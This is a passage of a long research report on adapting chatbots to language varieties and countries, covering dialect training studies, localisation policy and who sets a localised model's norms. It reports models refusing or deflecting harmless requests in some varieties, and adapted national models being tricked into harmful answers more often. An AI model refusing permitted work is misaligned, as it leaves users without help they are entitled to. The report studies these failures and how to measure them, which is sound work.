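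For communities that share a language, the problem is partly a matter of arithmetic. If two people in different countries send a model the same words and no other information, it can't tell them apart. Let a and b be the average views in the two countries, and m the view in the model's answer. Then

|m − a| + |m − b| ≥ |a − b|

When a prompt doesn't show which of two countries the user is from, the model's errors for the two countries must add up to at least the real difference between them. The model can split this error between the countries, or it can always assume the larger country, which leaves all the error with users from the smaller one. Better training can't remove the error unless the prompt contains some clue, such as distinctive wording or the name of the country.

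Naming the country in the prompt does not guarantee accurate estimates either. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the survey by Eriksson and colleagues in the same Arabic translation, and their average answers differed. The prompts specified which country to estimate, but none of the four models reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic.

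## Fixing the mismatch by instruction and by training

A company that wants its chatbot to suit another community can add an instruction to the prompt, have the system look up local documents, or train the model further. An instruction costs almost nothing, while training can be expensive. None of these remedies addresses all four failures: misreading the user, answering in the wrong variety, refusing or hedging, and assuming the wrong country's norms.

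### Telling the model what to assume

Instructions work best on the form of the answer. Most of the stronger models wrote good European Portuguese when Ferreira and colleagues told them to. An instruction may also prevent some misreadings, because a model told that Marta writes European Portuguese has one more reason to read *renda* as rent.

Norms are harder to fix this way, and a North Korean persona even made models' answers about the North worse.

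An instruction should give the variety and the country separately. For Marta's Brazilian flatmate, it would state that the user writes Brazilian Portuguese and lives in Lisbon. A settings menu that offers only "Portuguese (Brazil)" and "Portuguese (Portugal)" has no option for this combination.

Naming a country may also make a model more likely to refuse requests. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused some political requests only when the requests were about China. A company that adds the user's country to every prompt should check whether refusals increase.

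### Looking up local law

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt before the model answers. For Marta, it could search Portugal's tenancy law and give the model the articles on rent increases and deposits. The model would then not have to depend on what it happened to learn about Portuguese law in training. Retrieval mainly corrects wrong norms, and only where the right ones are written down. A passage in European Portuguese may also help the model use the right legal terms.

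A search of the open web for Portugal's tenancy rules may return mostly Brazilian pages, so the system has to find out where the user lives and filter documents by country. The model may also ignore the retrieved passages and answer from what it learned in training.

For North Korea, retrieval could make some answers worse, because the easiest documents to find are official ones, which models already rely on too much.

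The case for retrieval here rests on how retrieval works, not on a measured gain. A company can measure the gain for its own service by asking the model the same questions with no passages, passages from the right country, and passages from the wrong country. If the wrong country's law changes the answers as much as the right country's does, the model is using the passages whether or not they apply.

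### Early adapters

The first attempts to train models for different Englishes focused on reading. In *TADA*, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) built adapters for RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text but doesn't write it. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model and train without changing the rest of it. The researchers used Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program, to convert 1,000 standard English sentences to each dialect. Then they trained the adapters to make the model's internal representation of each converted sentence match that of the original.

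Average scores over seven tasks rose by 3.9 points for Singaporean English and 2.8 for African American English, but by only 0.4 for Nigerian English and 0.3 for Indian English. Most of the two larger gains came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. On the other six tasks, the gains averaged about 1.2 points for Singaporean English and 0.8 for African American English.

Xiao, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects*, tried to adapt a model to a new variety without using sentences in that variety. They trained a second network to produce an adapter from linguists' lists of a variety's grammatical features. After training on four Englishes, the network could produce an adapter for a fifth. On one task, recognising duplicate questions, this adapter generally did about as well as a TADA adapter trained on 250 sentences in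 the new variety, but for Singaporean English it only matched one trained on about 25.

Both methods make the model's internal representation of dialect resemble that of standard English, so at best they prevent misreading. A chatbot with a perfect adapter of this kind would interpret every user correctly but still answer all of them in standard American English.

### More text in Québec French

Continual pretraining trains a finished model on new text, here in the variety it lacks, using the same next-word prediction as ordinary pretraining. Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, tried this for Québec French with 86.6 million tokens, which is very little for the purpose. The text came from old books, Québec articles on Wikipedia, a Québec City newspaper, interviews, forums and social media. They trained three models, changing less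 than 1% of the parameters, and tested them on four Québec French tasks and four standard French ones.

After six passes over the text, all three models' average scores on the Québec tasks rose by 1.2 to 4.5 points, but these averages are misleading. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, gained the most, yet its score rose by 18.9 points on one grammar test and fell on both vocabulary tests. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 5.8 to 8.9 at choosing the right definition of a Québec expression from ten options, but random guessing would score about 10.

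On a second grammar test, where the model had to choose the correct sentence from each pair, Llama 3.1 8B had a macro-F1 score of 32.44 both before and after training. Macro-F1 measures how well a model does on each possible answer and averages the results, and 32.44 is exactly the score a model would get by choosing the same option every time. The test therefore couldn't show whether the model had learned any Québec grammar.

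Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) report much clearer results in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*. They trained nine models on 30 million tokens each and counted the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer. On the same Québec expressions, CroissantLLM scored 27.5 before any extra training, compared with 2.9 for its chat version in the first study.

Training on formal text (books, Wikipedia and news) raised CroissantLLM's score to 35.7. Models that started with higher scores gained less, and the two strongest got worse, with Llama 3.1 8B losing 1.4 points and Qwen2.5 14B losing 2.2. The researchers used the same small updates for every model, so a different training method might still help the stronger ones.

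Training only on informal text (forum posts, comments and interviews) lowered the Québec score in eight of the nine models but raised the score for expressions from France in all nine. A developer who tested only standard French would have thought the training was working.

The old books mattered most. CroissantLLM's score fell from 33.7 to 28.3 when Khan and colleagues left them out, but didn't change when they left out Wikipedia, which supplied twice as much text as the books. Doubling the mixed training text to 60 million tokens added only 0.1 points.

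The books date from 1800 to 1960, and Khan and colleagues suggest that they contain the traditional expressions in the test. If so, the gains may not help users much. The test's expressions come largely from dictionaries, and a model could learn them from nineteenth-century novels without getting better at understanding a teenager in Montréal.

Training on formal text also lowered CroissantLLM's score on yes-or-no questions about a passage from 56.2 to 37.7, only a little above the 33.3 it would get by always giving the same answer. When standard French was mixed back in as half of the training text, the score was 50.1, compared with 40.8 for a similar mixture without it, and the model kept its gains on Québec expressions. But its score for judging whether film reviews were positive fell by 7.7 points. The average over the four standard French tasks hardly moved, so it did not reflect either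 change.

Neither study looked at what the models write, so the evidence from Québec concerns misreading only.

### Training a model to write dialect

*DiaLLM*, from July 2026, tested whether training can change the variety a model writes, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The first step was continual pretraining on 18 varieties from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. The text came to 19.9 million tokens, about 1/290 of the Portuguese archive text used to train AMALIA.

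They then fine-tuned a broad version of the models on ordinary example answers in standard English, and targeted versions on answers that Multi-VALUE had converted to Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

Finally, they tried three methods of preference tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of answers, with the dialect version as the preferred one and the standard original as the rejected one. For the other two methods, GRPO and GSPO, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, a program scored them, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. GRPO adjusts the model token by token, while GSPO treats each answer as a whole. Both used the same reward:

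reward = 0.8 × D + 0.1 × M₁ + 0.1 × M₂

D = ln(1 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

D measures dialect. Each p is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer contains a particular feature from eWAVE, the linguists' database. The researchers used 20 features for Australian English, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian. M₁ and M₂ are automatic measures of how well the answer keeps the meaning of a reference answer. The researchers put D, M₁ and M₂ on a common scale before adding them.

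An answer that certainly contains five features gets a D of ln 6, or 1.79, and one with ten gets ln 11, or 2.40. Each added feature raises D, but by less than the one before. The reward doesn't measure whether anyone would talk that way.

GRPO reached the highest D of the three methods in every targeted model, but the differences were small. In Llama, D averaged 1.537 after targeted fine-tuning and 1.598 after GRPO. Because D is logarithmic, this corresponds to an increase from roughly 3.7 to 3.9 expected features per answer.

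The researchers also used a separate set of rules to count recognisable dialect markers, such as *prepone* (Indian English for moving something to an earlier time). GRPO produced the fewest markers in Llama and Qwen. In Qwen, the rate fell from 2.34 per 1,000 tokens after targeted fine-tuning to 0.87 after GRPO.

*DiaLLM* attributes the mismatch to eWAVE, which records a variety's features but not which of them make it recognisable. Several varieties also share many of these features. The classifier may have made this worse, because it was trained on Multi-VALUE's output and was less reliable on rare features. GRPO could then have increased the reward by making common constructions slightly more probable, without changing the text in a way a speaker would notice.

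People compared the Llama versions and chose the answer that sounded more dialectal. The first three rows leave out ties.

| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted fine-tuning preferred to ordinary chatbot | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| Targeted GRPO preferred to broad GRPO | 34% | 71% | 85% |
| Targeted GRPO preferred to targeted fine-tuning alone | 46% | 55% | 38% |
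| Method most often chosen as most dialectal | GSPO, 36% | DPO, 50% | DPO, 52% |

The evaluation was small. Each variety had two judges, who each saw 25 prompts per comparison, so every percentage rests on at most 50 judgements. The paper mentions paying the judges who weren't authors, which suggests that some were, but no judge knew which model had written which answer.

In the three-way comparison, the two judges of Indian English chose the same answer for only three of the 25 prompts, fewer than the eight or so matches expected from guessing. The ranking of the three methods is therefore very uncertain. The evidence better supports the conclusions that targeted fine-tuning made Indian and Northern British English noticeable and that GRPO added no clear improvement.

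A more dialectal answer isn't necessarily better, either. One of the paper's sample answers for Northern British English refers to decisions that "align with me core values", and one for Indian English begins "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". Someone who asked for serious advice might think the chatbot was making fun of them.

The training also lowered scores on general benchmarks. The table gives the broad versions' results on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The last column gives the range across the three preference methods.

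| Model and test | Original | After continual pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, BBH | 70.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 73.0–74.2 |
| Llama, BBH | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 30.7–48.0 |
| Gemma, BBH | 48.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 45.4–45.5 |
| Qwen, GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6–64.3 |
| Llama, GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 48.9–49.5 |
| Gemma, GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0–52.6 |

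On GLUE, all three models ended 3 to 12 points below their starting scores. On BBH, Llama fell to 30.7 with GRPO, while Qwen recovered about 20 points in preference tuning. Dialect training seems unlikely to have taught Qwen to reason, so the recovery may have more to do with how it formats its answers.

Repetition may explain part of the damage. The published settings list 64,000 steps of continual pretraining with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts passages of text, as it usually does, the models were probably trained on the small corpus more than a hundred times over.

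*DiaLLM* mainly addresses the language variety the model answers in. It doesn't test refusals, or whether the models learned anything about the law or customs of the 18 places.

### Ratings from several countries

*DiaLLM* used software to define a good Indian or Australian answer. Developers can instead ask people in those countries, but those people can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this limits what a model can learn.

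Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about which answers they preferred to everyday requests. Someone who is grieving, for example, might want a reply that appeals to their faith or a secular one. People disagreed widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

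Preference data usually come from answers that models write independently of each other. In one study, on average only 15% of sets of four such answers included one with traditional values. Telling a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

Models learned other values better when the candidate answers were more varied. Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models towards traditional, secular and other values, using prompts from PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations. With independently written answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, so training had hardly changed them. With the more varied answers, they won around 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn other preferences, but not that people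 in any country liked the outcome.

The researchers used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The experiment on behaviour didn't use this dataset, so the dataset's effect on a chatbot has yet to be measured.

The choice of countries could also strengthen an existing default. The Portuguese ratings come from Brazil and the French ones from France. A developer who adds them to make a chatbot more international could end up making its Portuguese more Brazilian. To teach a model that users in Lisbon prefer European Portuguese, the developer would need raters in Portugal to choose between answers in both varieties.

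Other researchers have changed the reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that balances the preferences of different communities. It improved the minority group's reward model by up to 7 points across seven countries. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) has the reward model list what local people would look for in an answer before judging it, which improved its performance by more than 10% on average.

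Both results concern the reward model's judgements. A chatbot trained with a better reward model won't necessarily behave differently, just as the chatbot Starling didn't adopt its reward model's ranking of countries. In principle, local ratings can influence which variety a chatbot uses, which norms it follows and even what it refuses, but only if the rated answers differ in those respects.

### Spreading refusals without adding too many

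Safety training needs its own data, and most methods for extending it deal with whole languages rather than national varieties. Miao and colleagues addressed the problem that a model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply in Swahili, even when it understands both. They located the units in each model that were active when it refused harmful requests, and traced how these units influenced each other from one layer to the next. Then they fine-tuned the models on harmful requests and refusals in English and other languages, changing only the parameters linked to the English refusal units (less than 1% of all parameters).

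After training, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.4% of one set of harmful requests in Swahili, down from 48.6%, and with 5.7% of a second set, down from 37.8%. Refusals also became more common in languages left out of the training data. In one such test with Gemma 2 9B, average compliance with harmful requests across five languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

Finding the right units may matter less than having the data. On the second set of requests, ordinary fine-tuning with a small adapter did as well as targeting those units for Gemma and nearly as well for Llama, though much worse for Qwen3 8B.

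Miao and colleagues checked for over-refusal with XSTest, using its 250 harmless English questions that look dangerous. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen, or from four questions to 14. They describe these rates as comparable to the base models', which understates the increase for Qwen.

They also counted refusals on ordinary exam questions in several languages, and these stayed below 1%. But exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests. They did not test Swahili or Korean questions that look dangerous but are harmless, although the training was meant to change behaviour most in those languages. A developer who adapts this method to Portuguese would need both harmless and harmful sentences about a *rapariga do Porto*.

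### A test a developer could run

A developer can check what any of these remedies changed by giving the model matched requests in both varieties. Speakers should write the requests, because software such as Multi-VALUE leaves out local words and sometimes produces sentences that nobody would say.

Each request needs three versions. A speaker writes the original, a second speaker rewrites it in the same variety, and a speaker of the other variety rewrites it in theirs. Half of the originals should come from each community. The two rewrites then give a fair comparison:

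variety gap = score on same-variety rewrites − score on other-variety rewrites

Suppose a model scores 90% on the originals, 87% on the same-variety rewrites and 84% on the other-variety rewrites. Comparing the originals with the other-variety rewrites would suggest a variety gap of six points, but three of those come from rewording alone, so the variety gap is three points.

Each failure needs its own questions and its own score.

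| Failure | Requests | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Questions with the same answer in both countries, some using words with two meanings | Correct answers |
| Wrong variety | Letters, homework and other text that someone will use | Answers in the user's variety, the other variety or a mixture |
| Refusing or hedging | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Full help, partial help, deflections and refusals |
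| Wrong norms | Questions about laws and customs that differ | Answers for the right country, the wrong country, several countries or none in particular |

Deflections should be counted separately because refusal rates can miss them. Suppose a model refuses five of 100 harmless requests in each variety, but deflects another five in one variety and 17 in the other. The refusal rates are identical, but the model fully answers 90 requests in the first variety and only 78 in the second. The test should also include some harmful requests, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

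Some prompts about norms should name a country and others should not, and the named country should sometimes differ from the one the variety suggests, so that the test covers Marta's Brazilian flatmate as well as Marta. Refusals should not count in the norms score, since a model that declines to answer hasn't applied the wrong law.

Speakers should judge the wording without knowing which model produced it. Asking them "Would you change anything before sending this?" is better than asking "Which is more dialectal?", because it would reveal exaggerated dialect as well as the wrong variety.

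The number of requests limits how small a gap the test can detect. Let n be the number of matched pairs, b the number the model gets right only in the first variety, and c the number it gets right only in the second. Then

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

With 300 pairs, b = 30 and c = 15, the gap is five percentage points and the standard error is about 2.2. The true gap could plausibly be from under one point to over nine. If the model's answers differed between varieties at the same rate as in this example, the developer would need about 1,300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap. Asking the same question several times reduces random variation, but it can't replace a wider range of questions.

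The developer should run the whole test and general benchmarks before and after each change, and look at each task separately, because an average can hide a loss like CroissantLLM's in reading comprehension.

Writing the answer key for the norms is the hardest part. Local experts can look up the notice period for a tenancy, but where the law and ordinary practice differ, someone has to decide which the model should give.

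## Who sets the norms of a localised model

A developer who trains a model on a country's texts, ratings and laws must still decide whose account of the country the model should give. Few people object when a chatbot learns to write *autocarro* for "bus" for a user in Lisbon, but people disagree far more about whether it should also adopt a government's view of its critics or its neighbours. Better training methods won't settle that disagreement.

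### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) allows localisation to change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers, but not the substance or balance of the facts in them. If a country's law requires OpenAI to omit something, the answer must include a notice of what type of information was removed and why. The company also promises to mark anything it adds.

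Such notices would help users spot deflections, which are otherwise hard to recognise. But OpenAI can only mark what it knowingly leaves out. When ChatGPT described Uyghur handicrafts in Simplified Chinese but camps in Traditional Chinese, the cause was probably its training text rather than a legal order, so the Simplified answer would carry no notice.

The policy builds on the *Model Spec*, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Each rule in it has a level of authority, and even hints in the conversation can override rules at the lowest level, "guideline". In the October 2025 version, localisation may not override any rule above that level, except to comply with the law.

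Two of OpenAI's examples show how it wants the model to answer. If a user asks whether Afghans still use *jirgas* (councils of elders that settle disputes), the model should explain why communities value them and mention that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. It should not add that modern courts ought to replace them. If a user asks about Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the protests and massacre of 1989. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model answers about the square's monuments and cultural heritage instead.

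The Tiananmen example illustrates the rule that no topic is off limits, which OpenAI classes as a guideline. Under the 2025 wording, a localised ChatGPT could therefore decline to discuss a subject without breaking any rule that the localisation clause protects. The answer about monuments would be harder to defend because the rule against misleading people by omission ranks higher.

A bigger gap is that these commitments cover only the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models, and organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow them too, but doesn't require it. In another example, a business instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model complies, although OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. A ministry could presumably supply its own position in the same way, though OpenAI forbids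 anyone to use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes".

OpenAI repeated in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, that it would never use its own hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. This promise covers only OpenAI's own products. Anthropic likewise asks its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, to give balanced information and use neutral terms on contested questions by default, and it lets businesses that build on Claude adjust this.

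### A version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localisation policy, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). The plan could test the policy. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

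| Reported detail | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is designing a fine-tuned version for the UAE government to use | OpenAI officials |
| It will accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the plan |
| The UAE hopes it will follow the monarchy's political line | One unnamed person who worked on the project |

The last row describes something hoped for, which OpenAI may not have agreed to. Albergotti also reported that the global ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE, with changes only where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

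The effects of the government's version depend largely on who uses it. A civil servant drafting a statement for the foreign ministry needs the ministry's position, and a human speechwriter would supply it too. But residents who asked the same model questions on a government website might mistake that position for neutral information. OpenAI's policy doesn't clearly prevent this, because a government service is not one of OpenAI's consumer products.

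On 2 November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Under the agreement with the government, its models help officials check permit and certificate applications against the rules, starting with food imports (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Another agreement runs for five years and will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools through Inception42, a G42 subsidiary.

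Al Bayan's longer Arabic account, *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يلتقي سام ألتمان* (2026), mentions no dialect version, political line or content limits. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid (2026) reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official told The National the partnership began early in the year, which fits the date of Albergotti's report. So the cooperation is real, but these accounts neither confirm nor rule out the political part of the plan.

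OpenAI has conflicting incentives. When OpenAI (2025) launched its programme for national partnerships, it promised citizens a customised ChatGPT on "democratic AI rails", as an alternative to authoritarian AI. *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the first partnership, with the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies. An Emirati investment company backed by G42 has since bought shares in OpenAI.

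### Building a national model instead

The UAE is relying on its own models as well as OpenAI's, although Amrani (2026), commenting on Albergotti's report, found it odd that the country wasn't relying on its own. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported in October on Jais 3, a model for Arabic dialects from an Abu Dhabi university and Inception42, which is also bringing in OpenAI's models.

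Other governments have funded models of their own. Portugal funds AMALIA so that it has a model that writes European Portuguese. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council started TAIDE in 2023 to reduce dependence on chatbots trained on mainland text. Pappano warns in *Is AI Quietly Undermining Taiwanese Identity?* that everyday use of chatbots may weaken a key marker of that identity. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to compete to build national models, and LG's K-EXAONE came out of that programme.

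*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, treats language coverage as one of the main considerations. If global companies already support a country's main language well, buying may be enough, while poor support for regional dialects is a reason to build. A government should also ask about the variety, since a model used in Portugal can support Portuguese very well and still default to the Brazilian variety.

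Whether national models serve their users better is a separate question. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, gave ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages, mostly from citizenship tests and school or civil service exams. These are the results for five languages, with the model each country or region might regard as its own:

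| Language | Home model | Home model's score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2 72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral 123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 8B | 61.4% | 95.0% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3 8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |

Qwen2 leads in Chinese by about four questions. The Norwegian and Thai comparisons are unfair because the national models are small, but neither model beat Llama 3 8B, the American model both were built from. The strongest case for national models is Korean, where HyperClovaX lost to GPT-4o but beat Mistral 123B and Qwen2 72B by more than 14 points, so a focus on Korean probably helped.

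Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' writing from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted Korean norms, without knowing which model had produced it. On practical questions, GPT-4o scored 4.8 and HyperClovaX 4.3. When the models had to continue a Korean novel, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3. With so few raters, the two models are roughly level.

Adapting a model can also weaken its safety training. Chae and colleagues made 750 attempts to trick each of several small models into giving harmful answers. The attempts succeeded 15.6% of the time on Llama 3 8B, and two to three times as often on the Thai and Nordic models adapted from it.

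These are 2024 models, but K-EXAONE's weak results on both Koreas in 2026 suggest that the problem persists. AMALIA's main achievement is its default variety, so none of this counts against it. A national model also keeps working if a foreign company changes its prices or policy. Governments that build one for these reasons have a better argument than those that promise a model with better knowledge of the country.

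*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) is more sceptical. It points out that the chip company NVIDIA labels multilingual models "sovereign" even though it fine-tuned them itself, and argues that talk of preserving a culture can disguise the extraction of cheap data work from its members. Users can learn little from a model's national label about who chose its training examples or who gains from it.

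### One set of facts or local norms

The case for giving everyone the same facts is that what happened in 1989 is the same in every country. A company that changes its account of history for one government will also find it harder to refuse the next one that asks.

Critics can reply that the global version also reflects the norms of a particular country. Alignment has moved models' opinions towards American ones, and chatbots often assume American rules. OpenAI's staff write and approve the Model Spec, although the company collects public feedback on it. An Afghan elder might see even the approved answer about jirgas, which refers to international human rights standards, as a foreign judgement.

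Many local norms don't conflict with a common set of facts. A chatbot can give Koreans and Brazilians different advice about what to bring to a funeral and be right both times. Conflict starts with the balance of an answer, because somebody has to decide which criticisms of a jirga to mention and how much space to give them. A rule that localisation may not change that balance assumes that the original balance was right.

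Letting the user's language determine the norms doesn't work either. Models understate how much everyday norms differ between societies. In 16 societies where Eriksson and colleagues could compare prompts in English and the local language, using the local language reduced this understatement by 22% to 69%, depending on the model, so someone still has to supply the remaining difference.

Governments that want to specify local values in a contract will also need a way to check that a model reflects them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, notes that national rules increasingly require such audits, but that a model's scores change a lot depending on how the questions are framed. It therefore compares models by rank, which tends to be more stable. An auditor could then say that one model is more deferential to authority than another, but a law that set a minimum score would be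 hard to enforce fairly.

### Who speaks for a community

Governments have a good claim to decide some of what a localised model does. They pass the laws the model has to describe, and elected governments answer to voters, which OpenAI doesn't. Estonia's education ministry, for example, is leading an effort to adapt ChatGPT for the country's schools, and hardly anyone would prefer that an American company choose the Estonian curriculum. The effort had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers by May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026).

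A government represents a state, but a speech community can be smaller or larger than a state, or spread over many. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, where Portuguese is central to immigrant homes. A parent there might want help in European Portuguese with a letter to a Luxembourg school. The Portuguese government has no authority over that school, and the Luxembourg government has no special knowledge of Portuguese. In the UAE, roughly nine in ten residents are foreign citizens, including many Arabs who speak dialects other than Emirati. A chatbot with an Emirati accent and the monarchy's outlook would represent a small minority of residents.

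The North Korean government could write the norms for a Northern Korean model, or defectors could review its answers, but neither approach would involve consulting the people who live in the North now. If the government wrote the norms, its 2023 law suggests that the model would have to avoid Southern words as well as criticism. Park and colleagues had defectors review the answers in LENS.

Where researchers can question residents freely, developers could take a society's everyday norms from what residents report in surveys, as Eriksson and colleagues did, instead of relying on governments or companies. Surveys would work better for questions like whether to talk on a bus than for politics, because people in repressive countries may hide their opinions from interviewers. Averaging the answers would also hide minorities' views, so the model should describe disagreement wherever the survey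 finds it.

The global version helps an adult dissident who knows that both versions exist and can reach both, but it does little for a pupil whose school provides only the local one.

### Guessing politics from spelling

A model can also adopt a government's position without anyone deciding it should, by treating the user's spelling or script as a sign of their politics. Even an OpenAI model's answers contained more Chinese state propaganda in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. Singaporeans and many Malaysians also write Simplified Chinese, but they don't live under Beijing's rules.

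Nearly everyone who writes Chinese in Simplified characters lives in mainland China, but this is a much less safe assumption about ChatGPT users, because OpenAI doesn't offer the service there. OpenAI is working with Singapore's education ministry on tools that help pupils learn their mother tongues, and for many pupils that is Chinese, written in Simplified characters. If the model's answers in Simplified characters are politically slanted, these pupils will get a slant that neither their government nor OpenAI chose.

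Guessing from spelling is still useful when a mistake would do little harm. If a user writes *autocarro*, the model should write *autocarro* back. For a question about tenancy law, it should name the country it is assuming or ask which one the user means. For a political question, it shouldn't use the spelling as a clue at all. OpenAI's rule would require this, since a change of script is a change of language and must not affect the substance of the answer. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

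### Disputed place names

OpenAI's line between language and substance is hardest to draw when the word itself is disputed. Spanish speakers call the islands that Britain governs in the South Atlantic *las Malvinas*, and a newspaper in Madrid can use that name without supporting Argentina's claim. In English, a writer who chooses "Malvinas" over "Falklands" is usually making a political statement.

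The UAE has a similar case. *Al-Khalij al-Arabi*, "the Arabian Gulf", is the usual Arabic name for the sea that Iran and the United Nations call the Persian Gulf, and an Emirati ChatGPT could reasonably use it in Arabic. But the UAE also claims three islands there that Iran has controlled since 1971, and Emirati officials call them "occupied". A model that used this word without attributing it would present one side's legal position as fact.

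A developer could test whether localisation has changed more than vocabulary by asking each localised version the same follow-up questions about a disputed place: who controls it, who claims it, and what the other side calls it. If the answers match, the versions differ only in vocabulary, but if one leaves out the rival claim, localisation has changed the substance.

A map label or a menu of countries has no room for the explanation this test requires. "Taiwan" and "Taiwan, China" both fit in a menu, but using the second asserts Beijing's claim. After the US government renamed the Gulf of Mexico in 2025, Google Maps showed "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. Showing both names everywhere would have come closer to OpenAI's rule, though many users in both countries would have objected.

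In Korean, even the ordinary names of the two states imply a political position. South Koreans call the North *Bukhan*, the northern part of Hanguk, their name for Korea. The North long called the South *Nam Joseon*, the southern part of Joseon, its own name for Korea. A model could avoid both by using each state's official name, but hardly anyone in either country talks that way. To sound natural to a reader in Seoul or Pyongyang, it has to use a name that the other government rejects.
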